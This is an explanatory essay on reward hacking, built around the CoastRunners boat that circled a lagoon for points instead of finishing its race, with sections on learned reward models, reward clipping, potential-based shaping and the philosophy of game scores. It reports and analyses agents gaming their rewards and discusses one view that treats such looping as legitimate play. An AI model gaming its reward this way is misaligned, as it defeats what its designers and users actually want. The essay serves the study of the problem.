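# Is a game's score a true reward? The CoastRunners boat, designer intent and learned reward models

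## Rewards, scores and three meanings of "true reward"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions maximize a number called the reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a simulated robot arm, a chessboard or a video game, is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current picture on the screen, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An untrained policy is usually little better than random, and training adjusts it, often over millions of steps, to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

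What counts is the total over a run rather than the next reward alone. Researchers call this total the return. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from step *t* onwards as a weighted sum:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the return is a plain sum of the rewards. If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for a little over a third as much. The formula doesn't include what the reward is for, so an agent can get a high return while behaving in a way that looks absurd to anyone watching.

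Someone has to supply the rewards, and games make this easy. A game score is the points total that the game keeps, whether or not anyone trains an agent on it. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into reinforcement learning problems. The software reads the score at every frame, and the reward is typically the change in score since the previous frame. The rewards over a run then add up to the final score.

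Most tasks outside games come with no score. Researchers may then use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of BLEU, a formula that rates a machine translation by its overlap with human ones. The paper calls such measures a poor proxy for actual performance and notes that systems that optimize them directly arrive at degenerate solutions.

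Another option is to learn the reward. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human or machine judgements to predict how good a behaviour or an answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means training a policy against a reward model that researchers have fitted to human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to deep neural networks. In their set-up three processes run side by side. The policy acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the predicted reward. Meanwhile a person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks the better one. The reward model, for its part, keeps refitting itself to all the comparisons so far, on the assumption that

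$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where *r(A)* is the total predicted reward over clip A. If the model predicts totals of 2 and 1 for two clips, it thereby predicts that the person will choose the higher-rated clip about 73% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the numbers that best account for the choices people actually made.

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks an answer, such as a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and checks its output) or a comparison with a known result. Like a game score, it is computed by a fixed rule, whereas a reward model's output is a neural network's estimate.

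### Three senses of the phrase

Researchers use the phrase "true reward" in at least three ways, and they seldom say which one they have in mind.

"True reward" can mean an exact reward, a number that a fixed rule computes without estimation. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, chose Atari games partly because they provide "well-specified 'true' reward functions". The inner quotation marks are in the original and suggest some unease about the word "true".

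"True reward" can also mean the measure researchers use to judge their agents after training. Christiano and colleagues hid the game score from their agents, trained them on comparisons, and then plotted the results against what they called the tasks' true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses such a measure to define reward hacking, the general name for gaining reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Under its definition, an agent is reward hacking if optimizing the proxy leaves it with less true reward than a base policy gets. In one case, the base policy is typical human driving.

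"True reward" can also mean what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which deals with AI agents that carry out users' written requests, equates the true reward with the user's latent intent, including the alternatives the user considered and rejected. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly refers at one point to "the human's latent (true) reward".

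The formal literature does not settle whether a game's score is a true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy reward function in a way that leads to poor performance according to the true reward function. This definition works for any pair of functions, so the true reward could be the game's score or the designer's unspoken wishes.

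Christiano and colleagues' experiments show how easily the meanings of "true reward" can differ. In most of their Atari runs, the score was exact and was also the measure of success. In Enduro, a racing game about passing other cars, they also trained an agent to keep level with the other cars. After roughly 1,300 comparisons, which the researchers supplied themselves, the agent stayed almost exactly even with the traffic for a substantial part of each run. The game's score was still exact, but it no longer measured what the researchers wanted, and they judged the result from videos. In their simulated robot tasks, they changed the reward itself. The standard tasks penalize large torques (twisting forces at the joints), and the researchers removed this penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torques. The "true reward" in that study was therefore partly the researchers' choice.

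An invented game shows the most important case. Suppose a studio releases a game in which the player drives a van and delivers twenty parcels to twenty houses. The game adds 10 points whenever a parcel touches a doorstep, and the programmers did not foresee that a player might pick a parcel up again. A research group trains agents on the score, hoping they will complete the round, and ranks them by average score. The best agent drives to the nearest house and lifts and drops the same parcel ninety times. It scores 900 points, while a driver who completes the round scores 200. The program counted every drop correctly, so the reward was true in the sense of exact. It was also the measure the group used to rank its agents. But nineteen houses received nothing, which neither the studio nor the research group wanted.

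### Whose intent

"Designers" here could mean the game's makers, who created the score for human players, or the researchers, who later chose to use it as a reward.

Bellemare and colleagues regarded this separation as an advantage. They wanted tasks created by an independent party, so that the experimenter's bias would not shape the test. But the makers of Atari games had no reason to ask how their scores would work as a training signal. Someone making a game for people can leave a good deal unsaid, because a player who buys a game about delivering parcels presumably wants to deliver parcels, and would soon tire of dropping the same one again and again.

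The researchers' intent varies more. They may want an agent that plays the game well, and Leike and colleagues write that an Atari score "captures how well the agent is playing the game". They may only want to compare learning algorithms, for which any exact and stable score will do. Or they may want something the makers never had in mind, like the Enduro agent that keeps pace with traffic. So the complaint that "the agent did not do what its designers wanted" is incomplete unless it specifies which designers. If the research group in the van example had only wanted to know which of two algorithms collects more points, its agent would have served that purpose and still defeated the point of the makers' game.

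RLHF also involves annotators, who compare the clips. Ibarz and colleagues found that in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the human annotator penalized the character's death while the game's score did not. They describe this as a misalignment between the true (Atari) reward and the human's reward. "True" here can only mean that the reward is exact or that it is the study's yardstick, since it would be odd to conclude that the annotator was mistaken about what good play is.

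### From intent to behaviour

A designer has an intent, someone writes a score rule to capture it, the agent receives a number during training, and the agent learns a behaviour. A mismatch can arise between any of these stages and the next.

The score rule leaves out parts of the intent that nobody thought to state, and the van game fails at this step. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes a parallel chain for written requests, from intent to prompt to solution. It calls the prompt a lossy projection of the intent, since the prompt omits unstated requirements and constraints the user took for granted.

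Researchers often alter a game's score before the agent receives it as a reward. DQN, the 2015 DeepMind system that learned a varied set of Atari games with a single group of settings, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 because the games' scores differed so much in size. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth up to 1,600 points, but the agent receives 1, the same as for an item worth a single point. It therefore learns to score often rather than to score highly, which in their view changes the objective and sometimes produces qualitatively different behaviour. Discounting has a similar effect, since the final score gives late points their full weight and the training signal usually does not. Hessel and colleagues observe that many agents do not directly optimize the "true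 objective" by which researchers evaluate them, using "true" to mean the yardstick. The clipped reward is as exact as the score, so the exact reward and the yardstick can be different numbers even within one experiment.

How much harm this does depends on the game. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that ignoring the size of rewards suits the design of many Atari games, so results tend to be good anyway. Hessel and colleagues likewise note that agents trained with a discount often get higher undiscounted totals, because a shorter horizon makes learning easier. A clipped or discounted score is a proxy for the game's score, one that often works well enough on Atari. With a reward model, the agent receives a prediction instead. A later section distinguishes estimation error, where the model mispredicts the stated standard, from specification error, where the standard itself misses what is wanted.

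An agent can behave badly even when its reward is correct, because learning can fail. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap. The agent may explore too little, or the rewards may come too rarely for it to learn from them. Tennis on the Atari is an example that is easy to mistake for reward hacking. In the benchmarks of Bellemare and colleagues, a policy that did nothing beat every learning agent at Tennis, since it never lost a point. An agent could even prolong a match forever by never serving, and the software lets researchers cap the length of a run for this reason. The score does favour winning, however, and a competent player would have scored above zero, so the problem was that the agents had not learned to play. Bellemare and colleagues explain that the game demands fairly elaborate play before any positive reward arrives, while simple behaviour is enough to avoid negative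 ones.

Goal misgeneralization is another fault, which the essay *Reward Function Design* separates from reward hacking. The reward is right, but the agent learns a goal that differs from it in situations unlike those in training.

The CoastRunners boat, which circled for points and never finished its race, has done more than any other case to make people doubt game scores. It raises this report's question of whether a game's score, if counted correctly, is what the agent ought to pursue or one more proxy for what the designers want. On one view, the score is the objective, because the rules of a game settle what counts as doing well in it. On the opposite view, every written reward stands in for something else, and *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) explicitly includes game AI among the fields whose practical rewards rely on proxy metrics.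 An intermediate view is that exact and learned rewards can both miss what people want but fail in different ways, so the exact ones should still have a separate name.

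## The CoastRunners boat: what it was rewarded for and what it did

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the boat in the company's December 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. In the computer game CoastRunners, the player races a speedboat against other boats. The goal "as understood by most humans", they write, is to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the others. However, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course.

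The researchers had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, which they used to measure how well reinforcement learning systems performed. They used the game's score because they assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. This assumption was reasonable for anyone who plays the game as a race, since a boat that follows the route hits the targets along the way.

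The agent found another way to score in an isolated lagoon off the route, where three targets reappeared some time after a boat knocked them over. It steered in a large circle, timing its movement to hit each target just as the target reappeared. Although the agent repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei add that the circling earned more points than a player can get by completing the course normally.

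The last claim matters more than the 20 percent. The human average depends on who played and what they were trying to do, and the post gives neither. People who want to win a race will not turn back for a target, so part of the gap may exist only because the humans were racing. But if no normal run can match the circling, circling was the better policy for collecting points, and more training would not have stopped it. The claim also covers any bonus the game may give for crossing the line. The post mentions none, and if there is one, it was too small to make finishing score higher than circling. The boat had learned to score well, unlike the Atari agents that did badly at Tennis because they had not learned to play.

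Clark and Amodei do not say in the post which algorithm they used, how long they trained the agent, how many times they ran the experiment or how many of the runs ended up in the lagoon. They also give no absolute scores or run length. OpenAI published a starter agent for the same software platform that used an algorithm called A3C, but there is no evidence that the boat was trained with it. The post is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn this behavior, but it doesn't show how often agents do. The boat's lead of only 20 percent over human players suggests that something cut the runs short, since a boat that circled for an unlimited time could beat any human total by any margin.

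The score was a "true reward" in that it was exact and was the benchmark's measure of performance, by which the agent counted as better than people at racing. But it was not what the researchers wanted. It is harder to establish what the game's makers wanted. The games portal JoriGames, in its *Coast Runners* blurb, tells players that the goal is to reach the finish line first on each of nine circuits, but this is weak evidence of why the makers gave points for targets.

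### How the score reached the agent

The experiment ran on Universe, a platform OpenAI had released about two weeks before the post. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), an agent sees the pixels on a screen and sends key presses and mouse movements, as a person would. Researchers could therefore use almost any program as an environment without access to its code. The first release included 1,000 Flash games (small browser games), but only 100 came with a reward.

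Getting a reward out of these games was difficult. Software can read an Atari game's score from the console's memory, but Flash games store their scores in too many different ways for this to work. Many of them show the score on the screen. Off-the-shelf text recognition could read it when the font was standard and the background clean, but was unreliable with odd lettering, moving backgrounds, flashy animations and objects that passed in front of the digits. So the engineers built their own reader using a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. It ran beside the game, read the score from a copy of the screen and sent the number to the agent over a separate channel.

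The neural network very probably supplied the boat's reward, though it is not quite certain that CoastRunners was one of these games. Clark and Amodei place it among OpenAI's experiments with Universe. The Universe announcement mentions "several racing Flash games" on which reinforcement learning had worked, but does not name them. CoastRunners is not an Atari game, and the announcement describes no other way to get a score from a game whose memory the software could not read.

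If it did, the agent received its score through a learned component, even though people cite this case to show what goes wrong with an exact reward. The component read digits, a task with a definite right answer. Nobody trained it to judge good play, so it was not a reward model. It could still have misread the digits, and an agent could in principle have learned to cause misreadings, for instance by steering to wherever flames covered part of the number. This worry is plausible because OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) says of Universe that its environments were "often unreliable due to screen-based detection of game state".

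Nothing suggests that this happened with the boat. The agent hit real targets, the game gives points for targets, and the circling is enough to explain the high score. The announcement mentions that the racing games needed standard tricks such as reward normalization, which means rescaling the rewards to a convenient size. Shrinking all rewards by the same factor doesn't change which behaviour earns more. The fault therefore lay in using points for targets to measure a race. This is a specification error, and it would have been there even if the score had been read perfectly.

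### What later accounts changed

Some later retellings change the story in ways that affect what it is evidence for. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a teaching text for the 2025 book *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, wrongly calls CoastRunners "an Atari boat racing game". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising things that AI systems have learned to do, also wrongly calls it an Atari game and places it in the Arcade Learning Environment. This error hides the fact that the CoastRunners setup used a score reader, because the Arcade Learning Environment takes its scores straight from memory.

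A more important change in some accounts is that researchers supplied the points. A shaping reward is an extra reward for intermediate steps, which researchers add to make a task easier to learn. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses the boat as its example of badly designed shaping. In this version, the agent "was given a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the race track". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the agent is meant to complete laps quickly and receives rewards for intermediate targets as an incentive.

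The researchers did not design the points for hitting targets or add them to another reward. They used the game's own score, and as far as we can tell from the post, it was the agent's whole reward. Calling the points a "shaping reward" is understandable, since targets along a route do lead a player around it, and the game's makers may have put them there for that reason. But the term implies that there was also a main reward for finishing, which the extra points outweighed. If that had been so, the case would be a warning about researchers who tinker with rewards, and we could learn little from it about whether a game's score can be trusted. Since the points came from the game, the case bears directly on that question.

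Clark retold the story nine years later in a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In this version there is a single "high-score barrel" instead of three targets, and the boat sets itself on fire so that it can run over the barrel again. In the original the fires were a side effect. Clark also recalls that Amodei said at the time, "I love this boat", because it explained the safety problem. Clark sees no difference between the boat and a language model that learns from some confusing reward for being helpful. In both cases the reward leaves out part of what people want. But the boat's reward at least gave the correct number of points for each target, while a reward learned from people's judgements may not match even those judgements.

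### Why circling pays

The post doesn't give points per target or times, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the course has 30 targets worth 100 points each and a good run takes 90 seconds. A boat that completes the course gets 3,000 points. Suppose a boat circling in the lagoon can hit three targets every 7.5 seconds, which is 300 points per circle. In 90 seconds it completes 12 circles and gets 3,600 points, 20 percent more than the boat that completes the course.

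The result depends on the timing as much as on the scoring rule. If the targets reappeared so slowly that each circle took 10 seconds, the boat would complete only nine circles in the same time and score 2,700 points, less than the racer. Dharna and colleagues think that in the real game, the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had stood somewhat differently or the track had had no lagoon. They note that rewarding a player for items along a path seems sensible until the items reappear. Someone who read only the scoring rule, "100 points per target", could not tell whether it rewards racing or circling.

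A fixed bonus for finishing the race can make it score higher than circling, but only if runs have a time limit. The boat earns 40 points a second for as long as it circles in the lagoon, but it can earn the points for the race only once. If every run lasts exactly 90 seconds, any bonus above 600 points makes finishing score higher than circling. In longer runs, even a large bonus can be too small. A bonus of 10,000 brings the race to 13,000 points, and a circling boat passes that total after 325 seconds.

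A time limit does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the limit is five minutes, the lagoon is close to the start and the bonus for finishing is 1,000 points. A boat that races at once gets 4,000 points, and a boat that circles the whole time gets 12,000. But a boat that circles for 210 seconds and then races gets 12,400, with 8,400 from the lagoon and 4,000 from the race. With this bonus, the best policy is to circle for as long as possible while leaving just enough time to finish the race.

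Discounting changes the sums, because it makes an endless stream of points worth a finite amount. Let each second reduce the value of a point by a factor of 0.99, let the points arrive evenly, and let the loop go on for ever. The loop is then worth

$$\frac{40}{1 - 0.99} = 4{,}000$$

The race yields a little over 33 points a second for 90 seconds, and then the bonus *B*, which by that time counts for only 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 percent, of its face value:

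$$\frac{3{,}000}{90} \cdot \frac{1 - 0.99^{90}}{1 - 0.99} + 0.99^{90} B \approx 1{,}984 + 0.405\,B$$

For the race to come out ahead, *B* has to be about 5,000, which is more than all the targets on the course together.

That figure holds only for this discount factor. If the factor is 0.999 a second, the endless loop is worth 40,000, and the bonus has to exceed that too. A more short-sighted agent can also be hard to draw away from the loop. With a factor of 0.95, the necessary bonus is about 14,000, because a bonus 90 seconds away then counts for only 1 percent of its value. So whoever sets the bonus has to know the agent's discount factor and the best loop on the map, but the OpenAI researchers learned about the loop from the agent's behavior.

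### Rewarding progress without rewarding loops

Potential-based shaping rewards intermediate steps in a way that circling cannot exploit. Krakovna and colleagues write that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are "potential-based". The idea comes from a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes it as a construction that preserves the order of preference among policies.

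The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. A state is the whole situation at one moment, which here means the boat's position and which targets are standing. When the agent moves from state *s* to the next state *s'*, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Suppose that the potential is the boat's distance along the course in metres. A boat that goes from 200 metres to 230 gets 30 points, and another 30 when it reaches 260. If it then turns round and goes back to 200, it loses 60. The circle has earned it nothing.

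The same holds for any circle and any potential. Over a path through states *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on up to *s*ₙ, each intermediate potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so that only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

On a closed loop the last state is the first state, and the sum is zero. The points in CoastRunners cannot have this form. After one circle the boat is back where it was and the targets are standing again, yet the agent has gained points. For a potential to produce that gain, it would have to be larger than itself. (On a track with several laps, the state must include the number of laps completed. Otherwise an honest lap is a closed loop too, and earns nothing.)

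The discounted sum over the path is γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀). In a run that never ends, the first term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, which leaves −Φ(*s*₀). This amount is the same for every policy that starts from the same state, so the shaping cannot change which policy is better. For runs that end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which again leaves −Φ(*s*₀) for every policy.

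This guarantee preserves whatever ranking the main reward already gives. If potential-based shaping were added to the original CoastRunners score, staying in the lagoon would still be the best policy. If shaping were the only reward, all policies would tie, because it adds the same amount to each. Shaping lets a designer give hints along the way without creating a loop that the boat can exploit, but someone would still have to write a main reward for finishing the race and decide how much a fast time, a good placing or an undamaged boat should count.

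### The remedies in the original post

Besides more careful reward design, Clark and Amodei proposed three lines of research. The first was learning from demonstrations, in which an agent imitates people instead of maximizing a reward. Since the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, the agent would too. Universe was well suited to this because it could record people's sessions. OpenAI had already used such recordings to solve some browser tasks that were difficult to learn by trial and error alone. However, an agent that only copies people isn't rewarded for finding a faster route than theirs.

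People could also judge the agent's runs or share the controls with it. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles. This is plausible for the boat, because anyone who watches it for half a minute can see that it is not racing. The following year, Amodei, Christiano and other researchers published the method of learning from pairs of clips.

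Clark and Amodei's last proposal was transfer learning, which means using what a system has learned on some tasks to help with another. An agent trained on many similar games might infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. Because the goal of a racing game is typically to finish the race, the inferred reward would favour finishing, however this game awards points. They thought this was closer to how a person would approach the game.

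They did not report testing any of these ideas on CoastRunners, and they pointed out how the last one could go wrong. An agent might train on many racing games in which driving off the road costs only a few points, and wrongly conclude that it matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher. They were also concerned about adversarial examples, which are inputs that look normal to a person but cause a neural network to produce a badly wrong output. If a network supplies the reward, they warned, there could be "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal in the real world. An agent that searches for reward as thoroughly as the boat's did might well end up in one. The boat, by contrast, stayed in the lagoon to hit three real targets, and a person who knew the scoring rule could understand why after watching for a minute.

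## The view that the score is the real objective

The boat stayed in the lagoon because of how CoastRunners awards points. On one view, the score defines what a player should pursue, so an agent that collects more points than people do has played well, however odd it looks. On this view, the researchers were wrong to treat a game about hitting targets as a race.

Supporters of this view can argue from research practice, since experimenters have good reasons to prefer a score they did not write. They can also argue that a game may have no goal beyond its score, in which case there is nothing for the score to misrepresent. The first argument is easier to accept but supports a weaker conclusion.

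### Why researchers trusted Atari scores

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competency, meaning one algorithm's ability to learn many tasks without being adapted to each. They asked for tasks varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice, and free of the experimenter's bias because someone else had created them. Five years later, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gave the same reasons and added that the games challenge human players.

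The score's independent authorship matters most here, because a researcher who writes the reward can keep adjusting it until the algorithm succeeds, and the success is then partly due to the adjustments. Nobody wrote the scoring rules of a 1980 cartridge to make a learning algorithm look good. Bellemare and colleagues also limited their freedom to pick convenient games. They tuned their agents on five games and drew 50 test games at random from a pool of 123. The pool contained every game on Wikipedia's list of 381 that had its own page, offered a single-player mode, ran in the software, and was neither a prototype nor adult-themed.

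Machado and colleagues apply the same principle to smaller choices, such as when to end a training run. Some researchers ended a run whenever the agent lost a life, which can teach it to avoid dying. Machado and colleagues recommend ending a run only when the game itself ends, partly because this keeps the researcher's knowledge of particular games out of the experiment.

The experimenter still has some influence. For every game, someone has to write code that reads the score and detects when the game ends, and decide how long a run may last. Bellemare and colleagues stopped runs after five minutes of play, and van Hasselt and colleagues after thirty. The length of a run can determine whether looping earns more than finishing, as it did in the invented figures for the boat.

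Supporters of game scores can fairly say that some apparent faults in a score disappear when agents learn better. In the 2012 benchmarks, doing nothing was the best policy in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape. But one of the agents that van Hasselt and colleagues trained in 2016 averaged 12.1 points at Tennis, compared with −8.3 for a human tester. The boat's score is harder to defend this way, because circling earned more points than any normal run could.

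All this makes a score a fair way to compare algorithms, but it doesn't show that the score measures what the game's makers or players care about. Machado and colleagues call the score a natural measure of performance but warn that it is "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress". They write that in some games, agents can maximize the score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal. They kept the score as their measure because most researchers used it.

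### What a scoring system does for a player

Philosophers of games offer a stronger argument. Outside games, people usually want something before anyone measures it. For example, patients want to recover, but a hospital that measures success by short stays may reward early discharge instead of recovery. In a game, it is less clear that anyone wants anything before the rules exist.

Bernard Suits, in his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, defined playing a game as trying to achieve a goal under rules that forbid the more efficient means, where the players accept the rules because they make the activity possible. A golfer tries to get a ball into a hole but may not simply carry it there, and nobody needs the ball in the hole for any reason outside the game. The rules of golf settle what a good round is, so it would be odd to object that a low number of strokes is only a proxy for what golfers really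 want from a round.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen develops this idea from the designer's side in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He argues that a game designer creates obstacles and also a temporary way of being an agent, with certain abilities and goals. Players adopt the goals during the game and drop them afterwards. Nguyen reports that Reiner Knizia, a prolific board game designer, considers the scoring system his most important tool because it gives players their motivation. Players of such a game learn what to want from the scoring rules, rather than comparing the points with something they already wanted.

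On this view, the boat's agent was in the position of a player who had never heard of racing and knew only that targets are worth points. Such a player would look for the place where targets come fastest. The OpenAI researchers expected something else because they had seen other racing games, but the score did not include that expectation. Under this argument, the description of the benchmark would need correcting, and the boat's policy could stay as it was.

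The argument is weak where it assumes that points set the goal in CoastRunners. Suits's definition gives points no special status. In a foot race, the runners try to cross the line first, and nobody keeps a score. A game with both a finishing order and a points total could have either as its goal, and players have to work out which from the instructions and from how other people play. Many board games have a rule that whoever has the most points at the end wins, which leaves little doubt about the goal. An arcade machine that displays high scores also makes its goal fairly clear. CoastRunners had a points counter, but at least one games portal told its players to finish first. The philosophical argument therefore supports the score as the goal of many games, but CoastRunners is a poor example of them.

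Nguyen also distinguishes the goal of a game from the purpose of playing it. People at a party try to win a silly game, but they play to have a good evening, so someone who wins by spoiling the evening has achieved the goal but not the purpose. In *The Score* (2026), he asks why scoring systems that are enjoyable in games so often do harm as metrics in schools, workplaces and public institutions, where people can come to pursue a simple number in place of their own, richer values. Part of the difference is that players can put a game's goal aside when the game is over.

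This distinction means that a score can be a game's real goal and still be a bad choice of goal. If circling in a lagoon earns the boat the most points, then on Nguyen's account a player who does this is playing well, though the designer may have made a mistake in choosing the scoring rule.

### When people farm points

Many players take the chance to score from loops, which they would pass up if they treated the score as a rough hint about the real goal. In Atari's 1979 arcade game Asteroids, the player shoots rocks, and a new wave arrives once the screen is clear. Flying saucers occasionally cross the screen, and a small one is worth 1,000 points, ten times as much as a small rock. Skilled players learned to leave one last rock drifting and wait near the edge of the screen for saucers, a tactic called lurking.

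Lurking works like the boat's circling. The player chooses not to move on because a valuable target keeps coming back. These players knew the game was about clearing rocks, but they chose the points. The machine's high-score table ranked them above people who cleared the waves as fast as they could.

Atari made lurking much harder in the sequel, *Asteroids Deluxe*. In both games, the ship and the saucers can leave one side of the screen and reappear on the other. The sequel's saucers could aim at the ship across that edge, so waiting there became dangerous. This suggests that the makers saw the loop as a defect, but they may also have wanted to protect arcade owners' income, because a machine earns money per game and a player who lasts for hours on one coin earns the owner little, whatever tactic they use. Atari also kept points as the aim and changed how players earned them. A supporter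 of the score can therefore say that the lurkers played Asteroids well, and that *Asteroids Deluxe* is a different game with a different best strategy.

That reply is right about the players but doesn't explain how the makers decided the game needed fixing. Lurking was a success by the score, so Atari's staff must have used some other standard, perhaps income per machine or their idea of a good contest, and they revised the game to meet it. The company treated points, which were the player's goal, as a means to something else.

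Researchers who rely on scores also use other standards. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) mentions an earlier system, HyperNEAT, which evolved a separate strategy for each Atari game. After repeated practice on identical sequences, these strategies could "exploit design flaws in several Atari games". Someone who took the score to be the whole objective would have no reason to call these features flaws.

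Machado and colleagues dealt with a similar problem. The Atari console has no source of randomness, and in the original research software the same button presses always produced the same game. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorizing a sequence of presses. The points were real, but Machado and colleagues wanted agents that make good decisions in varied situations, and they did not accept a score earned by memorization as evidence of this. They released a new version of the software with "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it has just chosen, so a memorized sequence soon fails.

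### Judged by the score, trained on something else

A practical objection is that many of the best-known Atari agents never received the score as their reward. DQN, for example, uses a neural network to estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring. Mnih and colleagues, who introduced it, tested their agents on the unmodified games, but in training they clipped the rewards, counting every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. Clipping limited the size of the network's errors, and therefore of its corrections, so they could use one learning rate for every game. They acknowledged that clipping could affect performance.

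Clipping can change which choice is better in Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, a pellet gives a reward of 25 and a ghost at least 100. If an agent has time to either eat three pellets or catch one ghost worth 200 points, the ghost adds more to the score, 200 points to 75, but clipping reduces each reward to 1, so the agent gets more reward for the pellets, 3 to 1.

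Simply switching the clipping off makes learning unstable. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the size of the corrections to the network across 57 games. Without clipping, the typical sizes for 95 percent of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so any single step size was far too large for some games or far too small for others. Their alternative, Pop-Art, rescales the quantity that the network has to predict. If *Y* is the learning target, which consists of the latest reward plus the discounted estimate of what will follow, the network learns from

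$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and the standard deviation of the targets. When these estimates change, the method also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back into points, stay exactly the same. The spread of the corrections fell to less than two orders of magnitude, and a 200-point ghost still counted for eight times as much as a pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues described this as "uncovering the true rewards", by which they meant the exact, unclipped points.

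In Ms. Pac-Man, reward clipping made eating a ghost worth no more to the agent than eating a pellet. An agent trained with Pop-Art instead of clipping learned to hunt ghosts, and its average score was 83 percent higher. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human tester is 100, the agent with clipped rewards scored 36 and the one with Pop-Art scored 70.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards with Pop-Art |
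|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 2,711.4 | 4,963.8 |
| Centipede | 2,090.9 | 12,017.0 | 5,409.4 | 49,065.8 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568.0 | 5,229.2 | 8,339.0 | 4,870.0 |

Van Hasselt and colleagues took the clipped scores in this table from an earlier paper, so small differences mean little. The differences in these three games are large, but the unclipped reward did not lead to a higher score in all of them.

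In Time Pilot, an aerial shooting game, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues thought that the Pop-Art agent behaved well, yet it scored much less, because the clipped agent's safer and more uniform strategy brings more points in the long run. They attribute the mismatch partly to discounting. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so they took account only of rewards within a dozen or so seconds. Anyone who holds that the score is the objective has to say that the clipped agent played Time Pilot better, which is defensible even though that agent received an altered reward and ignored the way to the next level.

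Across all 57 games, removing the clipping made little difference to the typical result. The agent with Pop-Art did at least as well in 32 games, and the median improvement was 0.4 percent. Hessel and colleagues later made the comparison with a different type of agent and found that clipping did significantly better overall. Training on the raw score without rescaling went very badly. So did training on undiscounted returns, which researchers use to judge the agents, although that agent did unusually well at Bowling.

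The score can still be the standard of success despite this objection. Researchers clipped rewards because it led to higher scores, which would have given them no reason to clip unless they were aiming at the score. But the objection weakens the argument from independent authorship, because although the game's makers wrote the score, the researchers wrote the clipping rule that converted it into the agent's reward. They applied the same rule to every game, so they could not favour one game over another. Van Hasselt and colleagues still object that the rule builds in knowledge about Atari games that does not carry over to other tasks.

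### Measured outcomes as rewards outside games

David Silver, one of van Hasselt's co-authors, later argued for using rewards of this kind far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) criticize the usual way of training language models on people's judgements, in which an expert decides whether a model's answer is good before anyone has acted on it. They call this "human prejudgement" and argue that it limits how well an agent can perform, because the agent cannot learn a better strategy if the people rating it fail to see that strategy's value.

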